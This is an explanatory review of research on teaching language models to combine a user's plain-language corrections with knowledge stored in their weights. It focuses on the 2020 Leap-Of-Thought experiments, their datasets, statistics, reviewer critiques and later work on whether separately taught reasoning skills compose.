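# Correcting language models in plain language: whether taught reasoning skills combine in new ways

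## What does it mean to teach a language model by correcting it in plain language?

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue or judge new text. It stores these patterns in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. When the model gives a wrong answer, its developers can collect better examples and train it again, but this takes time and users can't do it themselves. A user can instead correct the model in plain language, by typing a sentence that supplies what it lacked. The model then takes that sentence into account in its next answer.

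*Leap-Of-Thought* (Talmor, Tafjord and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a model that answers "no" when asked whether a whale has a belly button. A user then adds the sentence "A mammal has a belly button". To correct its answer, the model must combine that sentence with a fact from its earlier training, that a whale is a mammal. If it does, the answer changes without any retraining.

The user's sentence is an explicit statement, which is a fact or rule written in the model's input. The knowledge that a whale is a mammal is implicit because the model already holds it in its weights. Talmor and colleagues also distinguish facts, which describe a particular entity ("John Lennon is a member of The Beatles"), from rules, which describe a whole class ("Mammals have belly buttons"). An explicit statement is a correction when a user supplies it because the model was wrong.

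Much of the appeal of correcting a model in plain language is that a user can state a general rule and hope to fix all the errors that share a cause. A model that lacks the rule about mammals will probably be wrong about dolphins, bats and horses as well as whales, and users don't want to type a correction for each animal. But a false rule could also cause many errors. Talmor and colleagues warn that users could spread "fake" information this way, so someone would have to monitor and curate the statements constantly.

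People hoped to teach programs this way long before language models existed. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve "merely by making statements to it", with little or no knowledge of its workings. He had presented the idea at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, according to an MIT progress report by McCarthy and Minsky. The program was to work in a formal language and deduce the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew, much as in the whale example. McCarthy acknowledged that a machine carries out commands faster, but he preferred declarative sentences because they can draw on earlier knowledge, have consequences of their own, and require the instructor to know less about the state of the system. For example, "Say yes about whales" is a command, and nothing follows from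 it about dolphins. Nearly two decades later, Davis (1977), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, described TEIRESIAS, a program that let a human expert add inference rules to a knowledge-based system in a restricted subset of natural language. TEIRESIAS also explained how the system had reached its results, because an expert has to find a faulty step before correcting it. In both designs, programmers wrote the deduction procedure by hand, so a new rule would be used wherever its conditions matched, which is not guaranteed in a language model.

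### Three activities that share the word "teaching"

Nobody writes a language model's deduction procedure, so training has to produce it. Teaching in this sense means giving the model the ability to use statements, and it happens before users interact with the model. Talmor and colleagues did it by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a chosen set of examples, changing its weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on about 31,000 generated examples of reasoning about classes. Most of these paired a list of statements with a hypothesis, such as "A whale has a belly button", which the model had to mark true or false.

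Later, at run time, the user supplies a statement without changing the model's weights. The statement affects the model only while it is in the input, so in a new conversation without it, the model is as wrong about whales as before.

Keeping the statement for later is another separate task. A system can store it in a correction memory, from which it retrieves relevant corrections and adds them to the prompt when new questions come in. Developers can also train the statement into the model's weights. Talmor and colleagues had the memory in mind. They write that if a system can retrieve the statement in future interactions, it will fix future mistakes as well as the present one. Their experiments gave the model each statement directly, so they did not test whether a system could retrieve it.

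The abstract of *Leap-Of-Thought* does not separate these activities when it describes future systems that "constantly improve" through users who can "instantly correct" them. Instant correction needs a trained ability and a statement in the input. Constant improvement also needs a way to store and retrieve statements. The 2020 experiments provide evidence about the ability and its use at run time, where the model answered most test questions correctly, but little evidence about storing statements.

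The distinction matters in practice because different failures can look identical from the outside. Suppose a user has supplied the sentence about mammals and the model still answers no. The model may never have learned to apply a class's property to a member of the class, in which case only more training will help. It may have learned that but classify whales as fish, so the sentence about mammals changes nothing until the user adds that whales are mammals. Or the user may have typed the sentence last week and the system failed to retrieve it.

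### Skills, and how a model comes by them

Applying a class's property to its members is a skill, a kind of reasoning step that works on many contents. A model can use the same step to apply a property of mammals to whales and a property of birds to sparrows. Talmor and colleagues use the term "inference type" for a way in which two or more statements combine logically. In inheritance, whatever is true of a class is also true of each type of thing within it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "skill" for any reusable primitive that a reasoning task requires.

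Composition is the use of two or more skills, or two or more facts, to reach one answer. The whale question composes two facts, one from the user and one from the model's weights, but it needs only one skill, inheritance. A question that needs both inheritance and counting composes skills, and a model could be good at questions like the whale one but poor at this kind.

One way to teach a model a skill is to fine-tune it on worked examples. Much of the recent research instead uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own attempts and training rewards the good ones. For instance, He and colleagues give a model the list 1, 2, 3 and tell it to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from zero. The model gets a reward only if its final list is 2, 5, 4, 3.

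A present-day model will usually produce written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, before it gives that list. It writes 1, 2, 4, 3, then 2, 4, 3, and then the answer. The RoBERTa model of 2020 returned only a probability that the hypothesis was true, and any steps between the statements and that probability took place inside the network. Findings about one kind of model therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

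### Four kinds of generalisation

Suppose developers fine-tune a model on two skills. The first is single-step inheritance, taught only with fish and birds. For example, a salmon is a fish and a fish has gills, so a salmon has gills. The second is counting the members of a group against a stated total, taught only with bands. For example, the Beatles have four members and the input names all four, so Mick Jagger is not a member. The training distribution is the range of these problems and how often each kind appears. A test can differ from it in four ways.

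| Kind of generalisation | The user states | The question | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content for a known skill | A mammal has a belly button. | Does a whale have a belly button? | Mammals, where training had only fish and birds |
| A longer chain of one skill | A vertebrate has a backbone. | Does a blue whale have a backbone? | Several links (blue whale, whale, mammal, vertebrate) where training had one |
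| An unseen combination of known skills | A baleen whale has two blowholes. These two openings on a blue whale's head are blowholes. | Is a third opening on its head a blowhole? | Inheritance gives the total for a blue whale, and counting shows that the total is used up |
| A skill never taught | A whale can live up to 200 years and a horse up to 30. | Could an animal aged 90 be a horse? | Comparing numbers, which neither skill involves |

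Test problems usually differ from training problems in more than one way. The blowhole question combines two skills, but it also takes two steps, and every training problem took one. A model that fails on it may be unable to combine the skills, or it may fail on any problem longer than one step. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, argue that evaluations often conflate composition with length, and they test each separately. They used a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They trained small models by RL on puzzles with three or four numbers. To test length, they gave the models puzzles with five and six numbers. To test composition, they kept the puzzle size the same and removed from training every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, along with its four-number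 extensions. The models made progress on both tests. Given 32 attempts per puzzle, the smallest model found at least one correct answer to 68% of the five-number puzzles and 41% of the six-number ones, and it also learned to produce the withheld patterns.

It is also hard to be certain that a skill is new to a model. Developers know what they put into fine-tuning, but the original training text was vast and may have included examples of the skill. Talmor and colleagues tested part-whole reasoning (a hand has cells, a cell has atoms, so a hand has atoms) without fine-tuning the model on it, and took its good results as a sign that it had learned some of the skill in earlier training. Park and colleagues checked for such exposure by first testing the base model on the patterns left out of fine-tuning. The model could write these patterns, but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them.

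Researchers also disagree on what counts as a combination. An insertion followed by a deletion is enough for He and colleagues, since the second operation acts on the output of the first. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) are stricter in *OMEGA*, where the solution to a mathematics problem must fuse two skills rather than apply them in turn. In one example, they train a model to find the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials, then ask it for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. A good result on lists of operations is little evidence that a model can solve problems like that.

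Success at one kind of generalisation does not imply success at another. Long chains are harder than single steps because every step must be right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets a ten-step chain right only about 60% of the time. Mixing skills adds further difficulty. When He and colleagues trained models on single operations, accuracy rose only marginally on long runs of the same operation, and little or not at all on sequences that mixed insertions with deletions. Models trained on whole sequences did much better on sequences and nearly as well on single operations, but improved only modestly on tasks that needed new skills.

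The mathematics problems in *OMEGA* show a sharper split. After RL on easy logic puzzles, a model's accuracy on harder puzzles of the same type rose by 53 percentage points. RL did not improve accuracy on the problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots. Accuracy also mostly stayed near zero on problems that looked familiar but required a different strategy from the practised one. In one case, the model became much better at ordinary matrix problems after training, but its accuracy on unconventional ones fell from 70% to 40%.

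Results in programming differ for combining skills, but not for finding new strategies. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a model write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and trained it on separate features such as gravity or a moving container. Its score on several unseen combinations of those features rose from near zero before training to 60–70%, but its score on problems with qualitatively new dynamics stayed near zero. Their explanation is that the model can simply merge two pieces of simulation code, whereas the mathematics problems require new reasoning steps. This is plausible, but the mathematics and programming studies also used different models and training data.

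Training that helps a model combine more skills than before may not help it combine skills for the first time. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports experiments with chained algebra problems in which RL greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts when the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part examples. Without those examples, RL didn't help, although the model could already solve the individual parts.

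## Can a model be trained to join a user's statement to what it already knows?

To answer the whale question, a model has to combine the user's sentence with a fact from its own weights. In early 2020 the best evidence concerned an easier task, in which the input contains every fact the model needs. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained RoBERTa on small invented worlds described completely in English. In one, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, so the model should mark "Bob is green" as true. A program generated each world's facts and rules in logic, worked out everything that followed from them, and then wrote them out as sentences, so it could produce hundreds of thousands of correctly labelled examples.

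Clark and colleagues' models, called RuleTakers, answered about 99% of questions correctly on worlds absent from the training data. A model trained on chains of up to three steps also got 97.6% of five-step questions right, though one trained on chains of up to two steps got only 71.1% of three-step questions right. The models were less exact than a logic program. When Clark and colleagues deleted a sentence that a proof depended on, the models correctly changed their answer from true to false in 81% of cases. The best model scored 66.6% when crowdworkers had rephrased the generated sentences more naturally, and training on rephrased examples raised accuracy to 98.8%.

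RuleTakers treat anything they cannot derive from the input as false, which is called a closed-world assumption. This gives every question a definite answer, but it excludes the kind of correction a user would want to make. If the input contains only "Buildings have roofs", the right closed-world answer to "My house has a roof" is false, because nobody has stated that houses are buildings. Clark and colleagues wanted a model to tolerate such gaps. They listed combining stated and pretrained knowledge as an open challenge, and two of them, Clark and Tafjord, worked on it with Talmor later that year in *Leap-Of-Thought*.

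Talmor and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa on 100,000 RuleTaker examples and 50,000 yes/no questions about everyday facts, such as "Does an aircraft fly?". The RuleTaker examples exercise reasoning over stated rules, and the everyday questions exercise recall, but no training example needs both. In the test, which did need both, the input described what size of animal Chen wanted to buy and ruled out fish. The model had to recall the size of a particular animal and judge whether Chen would like to buy it. Over 24 pairs of animals, it was right 91.6% of the time. Talmor and colleagues were pleased with this but called the procedure "alchemy", since they could not tell what had produced the ability or where it would stop working. They therefore built a dataset to train the ability directly.

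### Building a training example

Talmor and colleagues took facts from three public databases: ConceptNet, which collects everyday knowledge; WordNet, a network of English word meanings; and Wikidata, which stores facts about people, places and organisations. Each database supplies triples of a subject, a predicate and an object, such as (chicken, has, feathers), that are known to be true or false. The researchers wrote a sentence template for every predicate by hand so that the program could turn a true triple into "A chicken has feathers" and a false one into "A chicken does not have horns".

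To make an example with the answer "true", the program picks a fact that links a thing to its class, such as "A whale is a mammal". It looks up a property of the class, such as having a belly button, and applies the inheritance rule to get the hypothesis "A whale has a belly button". It then adds four distractors, irrelevant but similar statements. One of them gives a property of another class, such as "A fish does not have a belly button". To make an example with the answer "false", the program starts from that statement about fish and finds a member of the class, such as salmon.

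| Part of the example | Answer "true" | Answer "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A whale has a belly button. | A salmon has a belly button. |
| Linking fact | A whale is a mammal. | A salmon is a fish. |
| Deciding property | A mammal has a belly button. | A fish does not have a belly button. |
| Distractor: property of another class | A fish does not have a belly button. | A mammal has a belly button. |
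| Distractor: link to the wrong class | A whale is not a fish. | A salmon is not a mammal. |
| Distractor: another fact about the subject | A whale can dive. | A salmon can swim. |
| Distractor: another fact with the same predicate | A car has an engine. | A house has a roof. |

(The program draws the facts for the last two rows at random, so the ones here are only illustrations.)

The program shuffles the statements and places the hypothesis after them. The model, RoBERTa-large, has about 355 million weights, large for its type in 2019 but tiny now. A small added layer converts the network's representation of the whole input into probabilities for "true" and "false", and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the right answer. Half the hypotheses are true, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

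The distractor about the other class is the main reason the model has to use what it already knows. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper by Talmor and colleagues, explained why. If the only statement about belly buttons in the input is the one about mammals, the model can answer "true" when that statement is positive and "false" when it is negative, whatever the hypothesis is about. If the input also contains the sentence about fish, one statement is positive and the other is negative. To pick the right one, the model needs to know that a whale is a mammal.

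But if the input includes the linking fact, the model can read there that a whale is a mammal and needs no knowledge of its own. Talmor and colleagues therefore removed both sentences about the subject's class, the true link and the distractor link, from half of the training examples. When they skipped this step, the model did well only if the input stated everything, and it answered "false" whenever a necessary link was missing, much as a RuleTaker would. This step is decisive for corrections because a person who types "A mammal has a belly button" will rarely think to add that a whale is a mammal.

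### Inheriting a property from a class

The test set had 1,289 examples, and none of their subjects or objects appeared in the training examples. Talmor and colleagues ran it in three versions. They also built 2,528 test examples of part-whole reasoning, a type of reasoning they had left out of the fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained ESIM, a 2017 network that starts from fixed word vectors instead of a pretrained language model.

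| What the input contains | RoBERTa, class membership | RoBERTa, part-whole | ESIM, class membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis alone | 65.2% | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| The user's kind of statement, with the link left out | 88.8% | 86.9% | 76.1% |
| All the facts | 99.7% | 99.4% | 79.8% |

The rise from 65.2% to 88.8% is the main result. The model already knew some of the answers, and the statement about the class corrected many of the others, even though nobody had stated the link. The comparison slightly overstates the gain because the model had little practice with bare hypotheses. When Talmor and colleagues trained a separate model only on bare hypotheses, it reached 69.7%. Compared with that model, the statement added about 19 percentage points, which is far too large to be chance on a test of this size.

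The 99.7% is much weaker evidence. Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking the Language Barrier*, trained a model on the same dataset without showing it the hypothesis. With all the facts in the input, it was still right 94.56% of the time. As in the worked example above, the hypotheses are phrased positively, and the statements reveal which class the subject belongs to and whether that class has the property. The model could therefore likely get the answer from the statements alone. With the link left out, it scored 68.98%, so the input still gave away some of the answers.

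Foroutan and colleagues repaired the dataset by negating half of the hypotheses and reversing their answers. They then replaced the subject of each hypothesis with a random one, which should remove the information a model needs to answer. Accuracy was still 83.08% when the input stated all the facts, but it fell to 51.46%, close to guessing, when the link was missing. So only the version with the missing link requires a model to use the subject of the question. On that version of the repaired data, two multilingual models of the same generation as RoBERTa scored 81% and 77% in English. Models can therefore still join a statement to implicit knowledge after the repair, although 88.8% may be a somewhat high estimate of this ability.

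The part-whole result is harder to interpret. RoBERTa may have learned some of the skill in its earlier training, as Talmor and colleagues believe. But part-whole reasoning has the same structure as inheritance, with one hidden link and one stated property, so the model may simply have applied the procedure it had just learned. In either case, the new kind of link did not need its own training. The model from the "alchemy" experiment had no training examples with a missing link, yet its accuracy on the class-membership test rose from 65.4% to 79.1% when the input included the statements without the link. So fine-tuning on recall and on stated rules separately gives a model more than half of the gain from training on them together.

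ESIM's result is a reason for caution about strong claims of reasoning. ESIM lacks a language model's store of knowledge, and it got one in five questions wrong even when given every fact. Yet the statements without the link raised its accuracy by about 15 points. Its word vectors place words with similar uses close together, and "salmon" is presumably closer to "fish" than to "mammal". A network can often pick the right statement on that basis without representing class membership. Such a network would go wrong on cases like the whale, a mammal that resembles a fish.

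### When the model's own knowledge is wrong

At 88.8% accuracy, the model gets about one answer in nine wrong. Adding a statement can correct these errors only if they come from a false premise rather than a failure to apply the rule. Talmor and colleagues separated the two causes by asking the model about the links directly. They gave it the hypotheses "A whale is a mammal" and "A whale is a fish" with no other statements, and they call its answers the model's implicit beliefs. The model had some practice with this format because its training set included 2,864 such sentences about other things.

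They then sorted the test examples by whether the answers about the links were right.

| The model's answers about the links | Real properties | Invented properties |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Some wrong | 70.0% | 66.3% |
| All wrong | 13.0% | 7.1% |
| Whole test | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| Whole test, after stating the facts the model had wrong | 98.3% | 94.1% |

When the model had both links right, it almost always used them. Its 13.0% score when both were wrong is even stronger evidence that it uses the links, because guessing would score around 50% and only consistent errors would score so far below that. For example, if the model wrongly classifies a whale as a fish, it picks the statement about fish and correctly infers from its mistake that a whale has no belly button. However, if each example depends on two links, the published percentages imply that the model had both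 wrong in only 2–4% of the test, which is a few dozen examples.

Talmor and colleagues then added the correct facts to the input for the 17% of links that the model had wrong, and accuracy on the whole test rose from 88.8% to 98.3%. Some of this rise was to be expected, because an example with its links corrected closely resembles the version that states everything, on which the model was already almost perfect. Users can still correct a model in the same way. If a statement has no effect, the user can ask the model about the link and, if the answer is wrong, state the correct fact too. This requires the user to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong answer, which the experimenters could identify from a database.

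When the test uses real properties, the model may already associate whales with having or lacking belly buttons, independently of what it knows about mammals. This could help or hurt its answer regardless of how it uses the statement. Talmor and colleagues removed the problem by inventing properties. In one example, the hypothesis is that a toucan is a "group-1", a label that means nothing outside the test. The input contains a rule that anything with wings is a group-1, along with competing rules about materials, shells and size. To answer, the model has to know that toucans have wings and lack the features in the competing rules.

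A model given only a hypothesis about an invented property can do no better than guess. When the input included the rules but not the facts about toucans, accuracy was 76.9% (79.2% in the paper's supplement). It rose to 94.1% when the experimenters added the facts that the model had wrong. These scores are lower than those for real properties, as one would expect when there are up to five competing facts to sort out and the rules mix classes, parts and sizes. But prior beliefs about the answer cannot explain any of the gain over guessing, so the invented properties are the cleanest evidence in the paper that the model combines what it reads with what it knows.

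### Counting

In their second set of experiments, Talmor and colleagues trained a skill that uses several statements at once, whereas inheritance requires the model to select only one. Earlier tests suggested that language models do not acquire this skill from ordinary text. The examples came from Wikidata relations such as band members, a person's children and a company's founders. Each example gave a total ("The Beatles has four members") and named some of the members. The hypothesis said that one more person was a member, which would be true of John Lennon and false of Mick Jagger. No total was higher than five.

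Here too the model needed distractors. The program added a fact about the membership of another band, The Carpenters, that band's total number of members, and unrelated facts, such as that Jeff Bezos is the CEO of Amazon. Without these distractors, the model learned to count the sentences in the input and ignored their content.

If the input already names all the members, the answer is "false" whoever the hypothesis names, and the model was right in 99.7% of these cases. If the list is incomplete, counting is not enough, and the model has to recall whether the person was a Beatle. Accuracy on these examples was 64.1% with the hypothesis alone and 73% when the statements were added. This nine-point gain is much smaller than the gain for class membership. Talmor and colleagues attribute the difference to many of the facts being obscure, so the model may never have learned them.

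A further analysis supports that explanation. The researchers ranked the members of each group by how probable the model considered them before it read any statements, then revealed them in different orders. When the input named a quarter of the members, accuracy was 5.5 points higher if it named those the model was least sure of rather than those it was most sure of. The difference was 2.7 points when the input named three quarters. A statement helps more when it supplies something the model lacks. This is encouraging for corrections, since users make them where the model has gone wrong.

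Reviewers of the paper by Talmor and colleagues questioned whether the model was really counting. Every example with a complete list has the answer "false", so a model could do well on them by recognising some other feature those lists share. One reviewer also suspected that the model rejected Mick Jagger because its internal representation of his name was too unlike those of the other names. The published version has two controls that address these points.

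In one experiment, Talmor and colleagues removed the total from the test examples. Accuracy on incomplete lists dropped from 73% to 64.4%, almost exactly what the model achieved with no statements at all, so the model was evidently using the total. But every training example had included a total, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input. The reviewer had recommended retraining the model without totals for this reason, but the paper reports only removing them at test time.

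The other control completed the list with false members, for example by stating that Mick Jagger was a Beatle. The model answered "false" every time, as it did for genuine lists. This is good evidence that it counts the entries without checking them against memory. One false statement can therefore lead it to reject a true fact. If a user lists Jagger as the fourth Beatle, the model can conclude that Lennon was not one. Training a model to use whatever a user supplies does not teach it to check whether those statements are true.

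### Whether later models need the training

These results date from 2020 and come from a small model that had to be trained on tens of thousands of generated examples before it could use a statement. One NeurIPS reviewer regarded this as the method's main limitation and predicted that stronger models, such as the then-new GPT-3, would soon use corrections without specialised training.

The prediction was too optimistic for models trained only to predict text. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested 22 such models, including RoBERTa, without fine-tuning. They reversed the arrangement of *Leap-Of-Thought* by stating the link and leaving the property to the model's implicit knowledge. For example, after "A wug is a robin", a model should assign a higher probability to "a wug can fly" than if the wug had been a penguin. Many models appeared to do this. Misra and colleagues then added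 a distractor, "A dax is a penguin", and asked in effect whether the wug or the dax can fly. Performance fell sharply, and several of the larger models did worse than chance when the distractor came right before the conclusion. The models had apparently been relying on which words were close together. Talmor and colleagues had put distractors in most of their training examples, and the failures in *COMPS* suggest that learning to ignore distractors was a large part of what that training achieved.

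Models trained to follow instructions do better. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four of them questions such as whether corgis are daxable, given that dogs are. "Daxable" is a made-up word, so, as with the toucans, the models could not have learned the answer in training. The models, which had between 2 and 9 billion weights and no special training for the task, applied the property to members of the class and not to non-members in 79–90% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

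Their errors raise the suspicion about ESIM again. The more similar two categories were, the more readily the models extended the property from one to the other, which explained many of the mistakes in both directions. By one of the measures Rodriguez and colleagues derived from people's judgements about objects, a bee is closer to the category "bird" than a penguin is. If a user tells a model like these a new rule about birds, the model will probably apply it more reliably to eagles than to penguins, and may also apply it to bees. Overall, class membership still affected the models' answers more than similarity did. People, too, are more willing to extend a new property of birds to robins than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

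Larger models may not be free of this. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) studied properties that models learn in training rather than from a user's statement. They found that, with a fixed amount of data, larger models generalised a new property by category less strongly than smaller ones did. They suspect that large models memorise the individual facts instead of organising them into categories.

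Joining a statement to implicit knowledge may not be a single skill. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, treat recalling a fact from the weights and reasoning over new information in the prompt as separate skills, which a model can have without being able to use them together. On that view, Talmor and colleagues were already training a combination of skills when they deleted the linking facts. Their first test of an untrained combination was then the "alchemy" model, which was trained on recall and stated rules only separately.

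## Did the 2020 experiment show that separately taught skills combine?

The abstract of *Leap-Of-Thought* states that models trained by Talmor and colleagues "successfully compose the usage of multiple reasoning skills in single examples", even when training contained no such examples. If so, developers can teach skills one by one without writing training data for each combination. This would save a lot of work, because ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 triples.

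The first evidence came from the pilot with the "alchemy" model, which was trained on RuleTaker and on Twenty Questions, the yes/no questions about everyday facts. The model scored 91.6% on whether Chen would buy a particular animal, well above guessing. That is 22 right answers if each of the 24 pairs of animals counts once. However, every question used the same template with different animals and sizes, so the pilot covers only one kind of problem. Talmor and colleagues add that variations of the task "work equally well", but give no figures for them.

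### The 185 hand-written examples

For the main test, the researchers wrote 185 hypotheses by hand, each with its own list of statements, and labelled each hypothesis with the skills it requires. The question about a third blowhole on a blue whale would fit in this set, since it requires both class membership and counting. To imitate real corrections, they chose hypotheses that RoBERTa got wrong without the statements.

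They then trained RoBERTa on six mixtures of four datasets: RuleTaker, Twenty Questions, and their own class-membership and counting examples. The table gives the results for the whole set and for the examples that combine class membership with another skill. The numbers of right answers, in brackets, are calculated from the paper's percentages and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Training data | Hypothesis alone | All 185 examples | Class membership + counting (25 examples) | Class membership + sizes (22) | Class membership + ages or years (23) |
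|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class membership | 50.8% | 62.7% | 28.0% (7) | 72.7% (16) | 43.5% (10) |
| Counting | 54.6% | 66.5% | 60.0% (15) | 45.5% (10) | 69.6% (16) |
| RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | 34.6% | 69.2% | 68.0% (17) | 68.2% (15) | 60.9% (14) |
| Class membership, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | 31.9% | 73.5% | 48.0% (12) | 63.6% (14) | 73.9% (17) |
| Counting, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions | 34.6% | 70.8% | 88.0% (22) | 59.1% (13) | 52.2% (12) |
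| All four | 34.6% | 85.4% | 84.0% (21) | 81.8% (18) | 73.9% (17) |

Within each mixture, the researchers shuffled the datasets together and trained on them at the same time, so the skills were separate only in that they came in different examples. The paper also suggests that developers could improve a model by adding one skill after another. That would require new training to leave the old skills intact, which this design did not test.

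### How many examples are behind each percentage

The paper does not say how many examples each column contains, but the percentages point to very likely numbers. In the column for class membership and counting, all six scores are multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 examples. Fifty would also fit, but only if all six models happened to get an even number right. The same reasoning gives 22 examples for sizes and 23 for ages or years. These numbers are inferences, but they also agree with the paper's scores for single skills.

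So the 88% that Talmor and colleagues call striking is 22 right answers out of 25. The usual way to put an error margin on such a score relies on the central limit theorem, which holds for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations showing that this method usually understates the uncertainty on small tests. Here it would give a range of 75% to 101%, which is impossible at the upper end. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For a proportion p of right answers among n examples, the 95% Wilson interval is

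(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

With p = 0.88 and n = 25, this comes to (0.957 ± 0.149) / 1.154, or roughly 70% to 96%. The model is clearly not guessing, but its true accuracy on such problems could be anywhere from mediocre to excellent. For the model trained on all four datasets, the intervals are 65–94% for counting, 61–93% for sizes and 54–87% for ages or years. The formula applies to examples drawn independently and at random from a larger pool of similar problems, but the researchers wrote and selected theirs, so the real uncertainty is greater.

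The overall score of 85.4% has a narrower interval, 80–90%, but most of the examples it covers don't test combining skills. The combined columns contain 70 of the 185 examples, if no example belongs to two of them. The model trained on everything got 56 of these 70 right, or 80%, and the next best model got 47. On all 185 examples, the model trained on everything led by 158 to 136. Part of that lead could come from knowing more skills and using each one separately.

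By the same arithmetic, the paper's single-skill scores imply that the model trained on everything correctly answered all 11 of the size and age questions that did not involve class membership, but only 35 of the 45 that did. The gap could be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if combining skills is harder than using one.

### Which of the skills were new

To show that two newly taught skills combine, an experiment must use a model that had neither skill before training and learned each from separate data. The model should then do better on tasks that require both skills than models that learned only one.

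Counting meets this requirement. It appears in about 47 of the 185 examples. The three models trained without the counting data got 16, 21 and 26 of these right, around or below the rate for guessing, while the three trained with it got 34, 39 and 39. The counting data also helped on the combined examples. Adding it to the mixture of class membership, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions raised the score on class membership plus counting from 12 to 21 out of 25, a rise too large to put down to luck with the examples.

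Class membership does not meet this condition, because the model that got 22 answers right was not trained on class-membership data. The model that was also trained on this data got 21. The paper attributes the 88% to "the model" without saying which one, so readers could easily miss the difference. The "alchemy" model could already join a statement to an unstated class link without special training. The 88% is therefore evidence that counting, a newly taught skill, combines with one that the model already had or had picked up from RuleTaker and Twenty Questions.

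This could still be called a combination of separately taught skills, since the model learns to apply rules from RuleTaker and to count from the counting data. But RuleTaker's inputs include every link, so the model must get the knowledge that a whale is a mammal, and probably some of the ability to use it, from elsewhere.

The 84% is the only result from a model trained on both class membership and counting, and we can't tell from it whether the class-membership data helped. The cleanest test would have been a model trained on those two datasets alone. If RuleTaker and Twenty Questions are counted as one dataset, as they are throughout the table, there are seven possible mixtures, and this is the only one missing.

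The other two columns were not meant to show two new skills, because none of the four datasets teaches a model to compare sizes, ages or years. RoBERTa had learned something about these comparisons before any fine-tuning. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) gave the original model sentences with a missing word and tested whether it chose the right word, such as "older" rather than "younger". It was right 98% of the time when the sentence gave two people's ages, 84% for the sizes of objects and 76% for years of birth. But when they replaced the birth years with typical ages such as 24 and 55, accuracy fell to 12%. The model apparently compared the numbers as ages regardless of the words around them.

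So the scores for sizes and ages could at most show a taught skill combining with an older one, and here too it is hard to tell what the teaching added. On ages and years, the model trained on everything got 17 of 23 right, but a model trained only on counting, which these questions do not need, got 16. On sizes, adding the counting data to the class-membership mixture raised the score from 14 to 18 out of 22, although these questions do not need counting either. Perhaps more varied training helps in general, or perhaps scores on so few examples vary by four or five by chance. Similarly, the "alchemy" model got about 92% in the pilot, where it had to use the size and class of animals, but only 15 of 22 on the hand-written examples about class membership and sizes.

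### A test made of the model's mistakes

The test used hypotheses that RoBERTa had got wrong, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be on ordinary questions. Given only the hypothesis, the six models averaged 40.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing a wrong answer to a yes/no question always corrects it, whatever the reason for the change, so a model that reversed all its answers whenever it saw a statement would go from 34.6% to 65.4% without reasoning. Nothing in the training rewards this habit, and the model trained on everything went from 34.6% to 85.4%, 20 points higher than reversing its answers would give. Still, 65.4% is a fairer baseline for that model than 34.6%. Two of the weaker mixtures, which also start from 34.6%, reach only 69.2% and 70.8%.

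Real corrections raise the same problem. If users add statements only after a wrong answer, the presence of a statement is enough to signal that the answer should change. A test would need many examples in which the first answer was right and remains right after statements are added.

Talmor and colleagues ran a further check in which they varied the questions systematically, filling templates with different words and updating the right answer each time. In one template, the question is whether a named person, such as John, can live up to a certain number of years. The input includes the facts that humans can live longer than a horse, for example, and that a horse can live up to 30 years, with a whale's 200 years as a distraction. The model has to supply the fact that John is a human and then compare the numbers. In the other template, the question is whether something contains, for example,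 protons. The input includes the facts that physical entities are made of matter and that matter contains protons, while energy does not. The model has to supply the fact that a frog is a physical entity and that light is not.

The model trained on all four datasets scored 90% on the lifespan template, up from 50% with the hypothesis alone, and 96.9% on the particle template, up from 25%. This is better evidence that the model wasn't just answering out of habit, because changing one word in a template can change the right answer. But the templates test less than the number of examples suggests. The lifespan template has 120 versions but only 20 distinct questions, because the six names it uses don't affect the answer. Those 20 questions differ only in the words filled in. The particle template has 32 versions, of which the model apparently got 31 right.

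### What the reviewers asked, and what the researchers answered

Several of these issues came up in the 2020 reviews of the paper by Talmor and colleagues. One reviewer wrote that the combination of skills was "only very weakly evaluated" and asked whether the model could compose more than two skills. The reviewer also asked for the size of each subset and said it was important to report the spread across several training runs because the test set was so small. The researchers responded to this reviewer's five numbered questions about the other experiments, often with new results, but not to the questions about combination. The published table still has no subset sizes or spread. The lifespan template partly addresses the question about more than two skills, since it needs a class link, a stated comparison and a comparison of numbers, but the paper has no separate score for examples that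 need three or more.

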